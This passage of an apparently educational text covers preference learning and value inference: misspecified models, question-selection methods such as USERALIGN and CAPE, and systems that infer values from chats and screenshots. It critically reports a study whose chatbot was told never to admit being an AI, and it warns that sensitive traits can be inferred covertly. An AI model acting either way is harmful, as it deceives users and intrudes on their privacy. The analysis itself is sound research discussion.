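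A third work trip makes this worse. The traveller picks a trip at (0.7, 0.2) over one at (0.4, 0.8), which limits θ to values below 26.6° and leaves a region only 12.5° wide. More work trips would narrow the region towards 19.1°, the angle at which someone who paid full fares would make the same choices. The traveller makes no mistakes and never contradicts an earlier choice, but when they book a holiday with their own money, the assistant will confidently suggest something too expensive.

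*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats some error of this kind as unavoidable, because a complete model of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. Standard models assume, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate. But someone may choose £50 today over £60 in a month, yet choose £60 in thirteen months over £50 in twelve. No constant monthly discount factor fits both choices, because the first requires a factor below 0.83 and the second requires one above it. The paper cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. It also cites work in which a mistake about the person's available options was catastrophic in some cases.

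Misjudging the situation has a similar effect. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies Bradley-Terry learning when a system has to estimate things it can't observe directly. Errors in those estimates add a separate term to the error in the learned reward, beyond the error from having too few comparisons. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the part that comes from wrong estimates.

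How much a slightly wrong model matters depends on how it is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a person who is a little mistaken about the task, or who is more or less random than the system assumes. If some reward close to the true one explains their behaviour, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The refund case doesn't meet this condition, because 19.1° isn't close to 60°.

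People often judge a situation by what it leads to. A traveller is glad to reach the airport because a holiday follows, and a system that mistakenly concludes they value being at the airport for its own sake might leave them there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a reward that confuses means and ends even slightly leads to severe misalignment. The example was designed to produce this failure, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

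An empty region is the clearest sign that something is wrong. Suppose the traveller with the refund books a private trip and picks the slow train over the express. That choice requires θ to be at least 56.3°, whereas the work trips require it to be at most 26.6°. No angle fits both, so there was a slip, the traveller's values have changed, or the model leaves something out. The empty region alone doesn't show which. As long as the assistant sees only work trips, the region never becomes empty, so a non-empty region doesn't prove the model is right.

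A posterior doesn't show the conflict, because it always gives some angle the highest probability. If the traveller chooses the express on ten work trips and the slow train on ten private ones, the posterior settles around 56.3°, where the formula gives each train an even chance, and it gets narrower with every further pair of trips. The conflict shows up as a pattern in the errors, because anyone who knew which trips were for work could have predicted all twenty choices.

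Designers can look for such patterns by fitting θ to some of the choices and testing it on the rest, or by fitting it to work and private trips separately. An assistant can also repeat an earlier question. If the traveller gives a different answer a month later, they may be nearly indifferent between the options, and a third answer will probably be hard to predict. If the answer changes whenever the employer is paying, the formula needs another term. An assistant that has kept only the edges of the region can tell that the region has become empty but not why. To find the cause, it needs the individual choices and a note of who paid, which is a reason to keep them until it has checked the model.

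## Learning enough from a few questions

The travel assistant has narrowed θ to between 14.0° and 56.3°. The assistant can narrow it further through *elicitation*, which means learning preferences by asking the person. But people soon tire of questions, so the assistant has to choose them carefully and recognise when it has asked enough.

### Choosing the next question

Suppose the assistant asks the traveller to choose between a fast trip at (0.79, 0.09) and a cheap one at (0.21, 0.91). The difference is (0.58, −0.82), which puts the boundary at tan θ = 0.58/0.82 = 0.71, or θ ≈ 35.3°. If the traveller picks the fast trip, θ is between 14.0° and 35.3°. If they pick the cheap one, θ is between 35.3° and 56.3°, so either answer rules out about half of the range.

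A question with its boundary at 50° would be riskier. The cheap answer would leave a range of only 6.3°, but the fast answer would leave 36.0°. If all the angles in the current range are equally likely, the fast answer is more likely, so the remaining range would average 31.5°, compared with 21.1° for the question that splits the range in half.

With error-free answers, six questions that each halve the range would reduce it from 42.3° to 0.7°. Progress is slower with more dimensions. If the region is a ten-dimensional box, for example, halving the length of every side takes ten questions, one for each dimension.

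Halving also has a flaw when people make mistakes. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) discusses a version of it for robots, called volume removal, which favours questions where each answer is equally likely. Two nearly identical options fit this rule well, because a person who can't tell them apart will pick each about half the time. A robot using volume removal can therefore show people pairs of movements they can barely distinguish.

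*Information gain* corrects this by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the person's own inconsistency:

information gain = H(answer) − H(answer given θ)

H is entropy in bits, as in the formula for empowerment. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what the traveller will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the assistant knew θ. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, so the assistant can't predict the answer but the traveller finds it easy to give.

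A question about trips at (0.529, 0.459) and (0.471, 0.541) has the same boundary as the question above, 35.3°, but the differences between the trips are one tenth as large. With the tenfold scaling used earlier for noisy choices, a traveller at 25° picks the faster trip 86% of the time in the question above and 54% of the time in this one. If all angles from 14.0° to 56.3° are equally likely, the question above yields about 0.41 bits of information and this one yields 0.008. The assistant would need about fifty questions like this one to learn as much as it could from the one above.

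*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) similarly describes a balance between how much information a correct answer would provide and the person's ability to give it confidently. Ideally, a robot would plan the best sequence of questions in advance, with a different follow-up for each answer. In practice, it picks the best single question, asks it and repeats.

Neither halving nor information gain accounts for how the assistant will use the answer. Suppose it only has to choose between the original train and the night bus, where the dividing line is 45°. With no further questions, it would book the train, which is the better trip at 73% of the angles in the range. The question that splits the range at 35.3° raises the chance of booking the better trip only to 77%, because 45° is still inside the range if the person chooses the cheaper option. A question that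 splits the range at 45° raises the chance to 100%.

The simplest such question is to show the traveller the train and the bus, but this isn't practical when there are fifty trips. Halving or information gain is also better if the assistant will use θ for many later bookings, but then it has to keep what it learns.

### Questions about the decision itself

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, ask only about options that could be the final choice. Their method, USERALIGN, helps a user find the best of several responses from a language model or image generator. It works as follows:

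1. The model writes a pool of responses, such as 20 answers to a question about what to cook for dinner. Another model turns each response into a list of numbers, its features.
2. USERALIGN finds the weights on those features that best explain the user's choices so far. The response that scores highest with these weights becomes the favourite.
3. It works out a *confidence set*, which contains all the weights that the user might plausibly have.
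4. It looks for the strongest challenger, the response that would beat the favourite by the largest margin under some weights in the set.
5. If that margin is no larger than a threshold, ε, it returns the favourite. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose between the favourite and the challenger, and goes back to step 2.

If x is the favourite, the margin is

largest possible margin = maximum of w·(y − x), over weights w in the set and responses y in the pool

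This is the favourite's largest possible regret, meaning the most the user could lose by accepting it. USERALIGN can therefore stop asking questions before it knows the user's weights precisely, as long as the favourite is nearly the best response under all the weights that are still possible.

The confidence set starts from the Bradley-Terry model. For any weights w, the misfit is the sum of −log P over the user's choices, and the set contains

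all w, up to a fixed length, with misfit(w) ≤ smallest misfit + β

The allowance β makes the set large enough to contain the user's true weights with 95% probability, however many questions the system asks. Pădurean and colleagues prove that a response chosen with this set is within ε of the best one with the same probability, if the user's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The guarantee requires many questions. In a test with two features, spiciness and how plant-based a meal is, the formula for β gives about 60 after ten choices. Ten choices can raise the misfit of any weights by only about 30, so the set still contains all the weights it started with. When ε was 1 or less, this version usually reached the limit of 199 questions without stopping on simulated users with 64 features.

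Pădurean and colleagues make the confidence set shrink quickly by treating every choice as error-free. After each comparison, they also remove all the weights on the wrong side of its half-space. Their proof doesn't cover this faster version, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### The study of 960 people

Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some chose food recommendations and others chose images. Half followed their own preferences, and half role-played a person from a short description. The questions came either from USERALIGN or from pairs picked at random. Participants then compared the selected response with the model's default response, without knowing which method had selected it. The win rate is the share who preferred the selected response.

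| Preferences and task | Response picked at random | Random pairs | USERALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, food, 10 comparisons | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Role-played, food, 10 comparisons | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Own, images, 20 comparisons | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Role-played, images, 20 comparisons | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all. For people using their own food preferences, ten random comparisons raised the win rate by 33 percentage points, and choosing the comparisons well added another 9. With 120 sessions per method, a gap of 9 points or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the methods were equally good. The 3-point gap for people's own image preferences could easily be chance. USERALIGN was ahead in every setting, including at half the number of comparisons, so it probably has an advantage, though the size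 of that advantage is uncertain.

Participants may also have been more consistent when playing a part than when choosing for themselves, which would help explain the higher win rates in the role-playing rows. The rows about people's own preferences matter more for a personal assistant.

Every participant answered a fixed number of questions, so the study didn't test whether USERALIGN stops at the right time. The evidence on stopping comes from simulated users.

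### Error-free answers and fresh starts

Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption of error-free answers by pointing out that their sessions are short and concern a single task, for which people usually have clear and stable preferences. This is fairly convincing for a task like choosing dinner. USERALIGN also did well with simulated users whose mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry model, although a single wrong answer still permanently rules out the user's true weights.

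If the user's choices contradict each other, no weights fit them all. USERALIGN then keeps only the weights that best explain the choices. Under those weights no response can beat the favourite, so the largest possible margin falls to zero and the system stops asking questions. It stops as though the estimate of the user's preferences were certain, when the contradiction should have made that estimate less certain.

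USERALIGN also starts afresh with each request. This fits the assumption of error-free answers, because a person's choices about tonight's dinner are more likely to agree with each other than with what they chose last winter. Pădurean and colleagues count the fresh start as a limitation, because earlier answers could reduce the number of questions. Starting afresh helps privacy, since the system doesn't need to keep the answers after the user gets a response, but it takes more effort from the user. Someone who asked for a dinner suggestion every evening and made ten comparisons each time would make 3,650 in a year, far more than most people would tolerate.

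### Filling in answers from other people

LoRe needed only a few examples from each new user because it had learned the rest from earlier users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to asking questions. Its system, CAPE, learns how people like to have things explained. Each task has 15 criteria, such as humour, formal definitions or worked examples. A typical user cares about only two to four of them, and CAPE can ask about five of them.

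Before it meets a new user, CAPE learns a population model from other people's complete profiles, which shows which preferences tend to go together. One version sorts people into hidden types. After each answer, it updates the probability of every type with Bayes' rule:

P(type given all answers) ∝ P(latest answer given type) × P(type given earlier answers)

Suppose half of all users are a casual type and half are a formal type. A conversational tone appeals to 90% of the casual type and 20% of the formal type. A new user says they don't want a conversational tone. This answer is eight times as likely from the formal type (80%) as from the casual type (10%), so the probability that the user is the formal type rises from 50% to 89%.

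That also changes what the system expects about other criteria. If 80% of formal-type users and 10% of casual-type users want formal definitions, the chance that this user wants them rises from 45% to 72%, although the system has asked only about tone. For their main results, Bose and colleagues used a version that makes these predictions with linear regression instead of types. It has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language model they tested it against.

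CAPE can next ask about either the criterion it is least sure of or the one whose answer would tell it most about the user as a whole. For each set of tasks, Bose and colleagues used whichever method worked better on separate validation data. In one of their examples, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both about conversational tone. One strongly wants it, so CAPE asks next about humour, while the other strongly dislikes it, so CAPE asks about formal definitions. Within five questions, it finds all three preferences that matter to each user.

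Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. The model's reward depended only on how well the final response suited the user, so it had little indication of which questions had helped. It often settled on a fixed list of questions, and on the maths problems it asked everyone the same ones whatever they answered. CAPE changed its next question in 39–62% of the cases where two users gave different answers.

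These tests used simulated users from *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by several of the same researchers. A language model plays each user from a written description, answering questions briefly and volunteering nothing. Another language model then grades how well the final response fits the user's preferences. On the scale below, 0% is the grade of a generic response, and 100% is the grade of a response written using the user's full list of preferences.

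| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask questions | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

CAPE's five questions add only about 5 percentage points, raising the result from 75.5%, which a system gets by treating everyone as average without asking anything, to 80.8%. Comparing 80.8% with 68.5% therefore overstates the value of the questions. Choosing them well matters even less, because five adaptive questions work about as well as six random ones. Most of CAPE's success comes from information about other people.

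CAPE therefore shows that asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily mean inferring less. After five questions, it produces a full profile, including predictions for ten criteria it never asked about. These predictions are harmless, but the same method would work for sensitive ones. If earlier travellers had supplied their incomes along with their choices, an assistant could predict the next traveller's income from their answers about trains. People who would decline to state their income can't object to a prediction they don't know about.

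Bose and colleagues consider their design good for privacy because it doesn't require training data from each new user and can run on the user's own device. These are real advantages for the new user, but the system may make confident wrong guesses about anyone who differs from the usual pattern. For example, a user who dislikes both chatty explanations and formal definitions would probably get the definitions. Bose and colleagues recommend that systems disclose when a response relies on inferred preferences and let users correct them. It would also help if the system predicted only the criteria that affect the current response.

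### When language models ask the questions

USERALIGN asks people to choose between finished responses, and CAPE selects from a list of criteria. Most people who use an AI assistant get less structured questions, which a language model chooses and words itself.

Li and colleagues built PrefDisco to test this. They made 10,000 pairings of a simulated user with a problem from one of ten existing benchmarks, in subjects such as maths, medicine and social reasoning. They told 21 models to find out the user's preferences before answering, with a limit of five turns. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark, or 29%, the responses suited users worse on average than generic ones. Each combination covers many conversations, so this figure doesn't show how often a single conversation goes wrong, although Bose and colleagues describe it as 29% of elicitation attempts.

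The models asked only about 1.4 or 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to match users' preferences better. However, when Li and colleagues forced models to ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved the match on social reasoning but made it worse on maths and science.

Models also answered less accurately when they had to account for preferences. They got 65.2% of the problems right when they answered normally, 61.8% when they received the user's full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. Most of the loss therefore came from having to satisfy preferences, and the rest from the conversation. Li and colleagues suspect, but didn't directly test, that models trained heavily on maths learn a narrow set of ways to solve problems and do worse when a user's preferences require a different one.

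The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The benchmark also covers only how people want things explained, which is quite different from their values. The three people who checked a sample agreed only moderately on which preferences were relevant to a problem, so relevance is partly a matter of opinion.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on more practical requests. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. When there were three preferences to discover, the models satisfied all of them in about 90% of medical conversations but only 20–50% of shopping conversations.

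One simulated user asks for restaurants in Mumbai and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asks about types of cuisine, then fine or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, so it learns that the user avoids spice from its third question. Qwen2.5-7B follows up on the user's interest in Indian food by asking which region of India they would like to explore. It then asks about dishes from that region and about festivals, and reaches dietary restrictions only on its fifth question. The broad questions work better for the same reason that halving the options does. An answer about diet rules out far more restaurants than an answer about festivals.

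In the most common errors, the models asked the right question but then contradicted a preference the user had already stated, or only partly accounted for it in the final response. Better questions would not fix this, and an assistant that collects personal information without using it intrudes on the user for no benefit.

The users in these conversations were passive, like those in PrefDisco. Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried active users in a summarising task. These users saw a draft summary at each turn and could comment on it instead of answering the question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%. The gain would probably be smaller with real users, who know less clearly what they want than a language model given a list of preferences. Still, showing people a draft seems an easy way to learn more with fewer questions.

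Developers can also train a model to start with broad questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) began with complete profiles of people's tastes in films. A language model removed one detail at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and wrote a question to recover each one. The researchers then trained a smaller model to ask these questions in the opposite order. It learned to ask about genres and decades before special effects.

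After the trained model asked simulated users up to ten questions, the overlap between the profiles it recovered and the originals rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. But the training rewards the model for reconstructing the entire profile, which is far more than it needs to suggest one film. An assistant that is supposed to learn only what the task requires would be better judged by the quality of its suggestion after each question.

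### When to stop asking

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) gives each question a cost and subtracts it from the information gain:

net value of a question = information gain − cost

A robot that follows this rule asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no remaining question is worth the burden of asking it. In the travel example, the question with its boundary at 35.3° yields 0.41 bits. A similar question in the middle of a range half as wide yields 0.16 bits, and one in a range a quarter as wide yields 0.05 bits. If the burden of each question is equivalent to 0.1 bits, the assistant should ask two and then stop.

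The rule makes sense, but designers may struggle to say how many bits a minute of a traveller's time is worth. An assistant following the rule can also keep asking questions after the decision is settled. If the traveller picks the fast trip, θ is at most 35.3° and the train beats the bus at every remaining angle. Another question would still yield 0.16 bits, so the assistant would ask it, although the answer couldn't change the booking.

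USERALIGN's rule avoids this problem because it looks at how much the user could still lose. Pădurean and colleagues tried different values of ε with simulated users who wanted travel suggestions from a pool of 20:

| Threshold ε | Average number of comparisons | Win rate against the default response |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 59% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 16.0 | 100% |
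| 0 | 20.7 | 100% |

The first comparison raises the win rate by 15 percentage points, the next ten or so raise it by about 20 more, and the last few have no measurable effect. If the user's choices are consistent, a knockout in which each winner faces the next response would find the best of 20 in 19 comparisons, without any model of the user. USERALIGN is therefore useful mainly when the user will accept a response that is nearly the best, or when the pool is very large. With 1,000 food suggestions, it reached a win rate of 91% after ten comparisons, whereas a knockout would need 999 to find the best one.

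The right ε also depends on the decision. A mediocre dinner suggestion is easy to ignore, so one or two comparisons may be enough. Someone choosing a long and expensive holiday may be glad to answer ten. An assistant can let people decide when to stop by showing its current best suggestion beside each question, so they can accept it at any time.

If the traveller makes no mistakes, the assistant needs at most two more answers to settle the choice between the train and the night bus. If they pick the fast trip at (0.79, 0.09), the assistant can book the train straight away. If they pick the cheap one, it can show them the train and the bus and book whichever they choose.

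## Reading values from conversations and records

The assistant could look for evidence of the traveller's values in what they have already written instead of asking them more questions. For example, a complaint to a friend about a ten-hour bus ride is evidence about θ. Language models can read months of messages, posts or computer activity and propose what a person values, or why they act as they do. This saves the person effort, but the system has to read a lot of unrelated private material to find a few relevant remarks.

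### From messages to a value profile

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that infers a user's values from their chats. The user exports chats from services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the software splits them into conversations wherever there is a gap of more than two hours. A language model then reads each conversation and rates how strongly the user expresses each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 (support for the value's opposite) to 5 (strong support for the value). For each value, the model also writes a sentence justifying the rating and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. The conversation as a whole gets an insightfulness score from 0 to 100 for how much it reveals.

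These scores determine how much each conversation counts:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insightfulness / 100) × confidence / 100

The user's score for a value is the average of its ratings, weighted this way. Suppose a long conversation about a job offer gets a 4 for security, with insightfulness 90 and confidence 80. Its weight is 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.74. A short exchange about locking a bicycle gets a 2, with insightfulness 10 and confidence 20. Its weight is 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.06. The user's score for security is then 3.86.

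If a conversation contains no evidence about a value, the model records "no data" and the average leaves that conversation out. Suppose a third conversation is about a film and doesn't touch on security. If the model had to rate security and gave it a 1, with insightfulness 50 and confidence 80, the score would fall from 3.86 to 2.78. The profile would then show the person leaning slightly against security only because they once talked about a film. When Koo and colleagues left out the "no data" option in pilot tests, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up.

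The travel assistant has to treat silence in the same way. If the traveller's messages never mention fares, the range for θ stays at 14.0° to 56.3°. The traveller may always buy the cheapest ticket and see no reason to discuss it, but an assistant that took the silence for indifference to price would favour the lower end of that range and book the train.

### A month of chats with a friendly bot

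Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a language model could work out people's values from casual conversation. They recruited 20 people in their twenties, with 15 cultural identities among them, through personal and professional networks. Each participant filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers 19 values, and chatted for about a month with a bot called Day. On average, participants sent Day 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting, although the study required only 40 minutes.

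Day's instructions were to act as a good friend and never admit to being an AI. They didn't mention values. But at the start of each session, a second model read the participant's earlier messages and wrote a strategy for Day. In one of the two prompts for this strategy, the model was asked about the person's core motivations, fears and values. So Yun and colleagues are only partly right to present the chats as ordinary conversation in which values came up naturally.

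In an interview afterwards, participants judged the results in three stages, starting by exploring a map of their own conversations. The system had extracted 2,207 topics from the 20 chat histories and sorted them into areas of life such as work and leisure, with a score for how positively the person spoke about each. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the map was accurate, though one said the level of detail made her feel exposed.

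The next stage tested whether an AI could answer on someone's behalf. Participants read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility wealthy people have to society, and rated how much each answer sounded like them. The scale below runs from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me").

| What the AI worked from | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chat history | 77% |
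| The participant's 19 questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant's apparent values | 35% |

Using a month of conversation worked only slightly better than using 19 numbers. That advantage may have little to do with values, because participants rated content and style together, and an AI that has read someone's messages can copy how they write.

In the last stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the questionnaire as if it were the participant. For each item it gave a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level and evidence from the chats. Its scores matched the participants' own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58.

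Yun and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but some of it would probably arise without any knowledge of the individual. Two people who answered at random would be within a point of each other 44% of the time. People also tend to give similar answers to some items. On the value of forming one's own opinions, the AI came within one point 75% of the time, yet agreement beyond chance was almost zero (0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Most participants probably rated this value highly, so a high guess was usually close but didn't distinguish one person from another. Agreement beyond chance was highest for humility (0.48), although the AI came within one point only 59% of the time. Comparing the AI's guesses with guesses based on the average participant's profile would show how much the chats added. In the tests of CAPE, such an average accounted for most of the system's success.

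Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the AI. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and five chose the AI's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle, and that the AI's more opinionated answers suited her better. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard too, and some of the differences between the charts come from errors in people's own answers.

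By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed AI can understand human values, and 7 believed it can have them. Yun and colleagues treat these answers as evidence of how people perceive the AI, not as proof that it was accurate. This caution is justified because several participants changed their minds about their own answers after reading the AI's explanations.

### Different values with different people

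A single profile can hide differences in how a person behaves with different people. Someone may argue for their own judgement with a colleague but defer to their mother on the same question. Koo and colleagues therefore make a separate profile for each relationship. They call the values a person expresses in that relationship *demonstrated values*.

In a test of the system, 18 people, mostly students, supplied 79 chats with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. The software set aside some of the chats and tried to match each one to the right relationship using only that chat's value ratings. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for random guesses. The values people express seem to vary with the relationship, but a single chat is weak evidence of which relationship it belongs to.

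Before seeing any profiles, participants also answered up to ten questions about whether they show more of a certain value towards one person or group than another. Excluding answers of "neither", their answers matched the software's about 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The questions covered the largest differences the software found for each person. The software is probably less reliable on smaller differences, which people also find harder to judge.

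The interviews suggest that many of the differences came from people's roles and the subject of the chat. One participant expressed a lot of achievement in one group because it was devoted to completing video games as fast as possible. Another, who had worked on two student projects, expressed more power and less benevolence in the chat for the project he led than in the chat for the one where he was an ordinary member. Neither chat is enough to tell how much he values power in general.

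A priority that appears in only one relationship may not be a value, because values hold across many situations. One participant thought that her most variable scores showed how she treats different people, while her stable scores described her. If the travel assistant read only the traveller's work chats, it would risk the same error as if it learned only from trips that an employer paid for. The traveller may tell colleagues that time matters most, then plan the family holiday around the cheapest fares.

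Some important conversations never appear in the chats. One participant texted his friends but called his father about anything serious. Participants also chose which chats to supply, and several in the pilot tests said they held back the most sensitive ones. That was a sensible way to protect their privacy, but the profiles may therefore omit the relationships in which people express their values most strongly.

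### Readers disagree about the same text

Even when a system has the right text, it isn't obvious which values the text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from the social network X for each of Schwartz's 19 refined values. After training on what the values mean, each participant rated 30 posts, which produced 32,370 ratings of 5,211 posts. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for equality and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed strongly about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble when judging others, while others saw little humility in it.

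Epstein and colleagues measured agreement by how similarly two sets of ratings ranked the 19 values for a post:

| Whose ratings they compared with one person's | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on averaged ratings | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

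All these numbers are low, partly because the measure penalises small disagreements heavily. Most posts express few values, and if two people each see only one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly below zero even though they agree on the other 17. The comparison between rows is more informative. People agreed with each other more than with the untrained model, but less than with the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model learned from averaged ratings, which cancel out individual quirks, so its ratings are closer to most people's than any one person's are. Its higher agreement therefore doesn't show that it understands posts better than people do.

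Some of the disagreement reflects the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a reader held the value predicted whether they would see it in a post. A profile drawn from someone's writing therefore partly reflects the reader, and a language model's reading partly reflects its training. Nobody in this study asked the people who wrote the posts what they valued, so even perfect agreement among readers wouldn't show that they were right.

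To adjust the model to an individual, Epstein and colleagues had each participant answer 25 extra questions about how strongly a given post expresses a given value. They had chosen these questions in an earlier study of 51 people because the answers explained most of the differences between raters. Another algorithm then combined the answers with the fine-tuned model's ratings to predict which values that participant would see in new posts. An assistant could use this method to learn what its user means by words like "security" before it rates the user's messages. Unlike a chat history, the posts in these questions contain nothing private about the user, though the answers reveal something about how the user thinks.

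### From screenshots to motives

Computer activity can reveal things that people never write down. *General user models*, a method by Shaikh and colleagues, use what someone does on their computer to produce statements about their behaviour and preferences, and revise these statements as more observations come in. One statement was that a man used a particular website to time his work sessions, and another was that a woman was applying for a PhD.

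Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, argue that such facts aren't enough for an assistant to be really helpful. If a student often has ChatGPT do her homework, an assistant that knows only this will help her do it faster, although she may want to learn the subject and lack the time. Their own method tries to infer the motive behind the behaviour in three layers:

1. The software takes screenshots as the person types and clicks. One model describes what the person is doing, and these descriptions form the bottom layer.
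2. Another model looks for descriptions from the same day that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive that would explain each group.
3. The model repeats this with the motives from different days, to separate lasting patterns from those that belong to one day or setting. Each final statement comes with a note of where it applies and links to the evidence below it.

The name comes from the web of links between the layers, since one observation can support several motives. Suppose someone spends the morning on administrative tasks. This suggests a habit of overcommitting if they have also offered to take on more work for the lab, or a habit of doing easy work to avoid hard work if they have also neglected a list of urgent tasks. The method sensibly keeps both possibilities open, but it can't determine from the screen which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour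 alone isn't enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Here the assumptions needed to separate them come from the language model's training, where users can't easily examine them.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods with nine people, who recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements that each method produced about them. On a scale from −3 to 3, statements from behavior latticing averaged 1.17 for depth and 1.30 for accuracy, while those from the general user model averaged −0.37 and 1.72. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method provides depth without sacrificing accuracy. Because only nine people took part, a safer conclusion is that the study didn't settle whether latticing is less accurate.

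A statement counted as deep if it revealed something important about who the person is, as opposed to what they do. A statement about the website someone uses to time their work could hardly score well. Accuracy ratings also have a weakness, because participants can accept statements that are true of many people. One participant accepted that they pursue many commitments without a clear focus, which would fit a lot of students. A stricter test would mix in statements about other people and check whether participants could pick out their own.

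In a second study, Zhao and colleagues gave the inferred motives to an AI agent and had 12 other people rate the help it proposed. One participant was writing a project report and tended to switch to social media when she felt unsure about her work. An agent that knew only about the task proposed an outline, while the agent that also knew about this habit proposed splitting the report into small steps with scheduled breaks. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the proposals based on motives 4.60 on average for addressing their underlying needs, and the others 3.84. Both kinds of proposal scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is better evidence that motives can be useful, but the comparison agent had no general user model, so the study doesn't show whether motives help more than a good record of facts.

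### How much private material is worth reading

| Method | What it reads | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the questionnaire for someone | About 159 messages to a chatbot per person | Within one point of the person's own score 64% of the time |
| Value Faces | Private chats with three to seven people or groups | Agreed with 71% of the user's clear answers about large differences |
| Adjusting to one reader | 25 ratings of public posts | Raised agreement with that reader from 0.294 to 0.334 |
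| General user model | Screenshots from four days or more | Accuracy of 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3 |
| Behavior latticing | The same screenshots | Accuracy of 1.30, but much greater depth |

These results measure different things, so they don't show which method is most accurate, and the comparisons within each study are more useful. In Yun and colleagues' study, the questionnaire took about 20 minutes, and most participants preferred its chart to the one the AI drew from a month of conversation. If a system needs to learn someone's general values and the person is willing to answer questions, it is hard to justify reading their chats instead.

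Chats are more useful for things a questionnaire doesn't ask about. Value Faces can show someone how they behave in different relationships, which a single set of scores can't. But the language model has to read other people's messages too, because the user's words often make no sense without them. Koo and colleagues replace everyone's names with labels, run the model on computers their university controls, and delete the text afterwards. These measures limit who sees the messages, but the user's friends still contribute private material to a profile they may not know about.

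General user models and behavior latticing observe the same screenshots, so they are equally intrusive in that respect, but latticing also makes more intrusive inferences, such as claims about avoidance, insecurity or the need for approval. That may be acceptable to someone who wants help with their working habits. It makes little sense for booking a train, where even the general user model would collect far more than the assistant could use. The assistant can learn more about θ from one forwarded message in which the traveller compares two fares than from most days of screenshots.

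### Signs that a profile is wrong

A low rating with no evidence behind it is one of the easiest errors to spot. In Yun and colleagues' study, one participant rated himself 5 out of 6 for caring that his country is secure and stable. The AI gave him 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. The prompt for this task asked for a score on every item and had no option for missing evidence. After reading the AI's explanation, the participant began to doubt his own answer, so letting users review their profiles won't reliably correct this kind of mistake. The system should leave a rating blank when it has no evidence for one.

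A gap in the evidence can also lead a model to fall back on a stereotype. One participant noticed that the AI ranked technology and maths above everything he hadn't discussed. Across the group, it tended to overstate independence and understate tradition and power. Developers can check for such biases by comparing the AI's average scores with people's own. If nearly everyone's profile is wrong in the same direction, the model is probably the cause.

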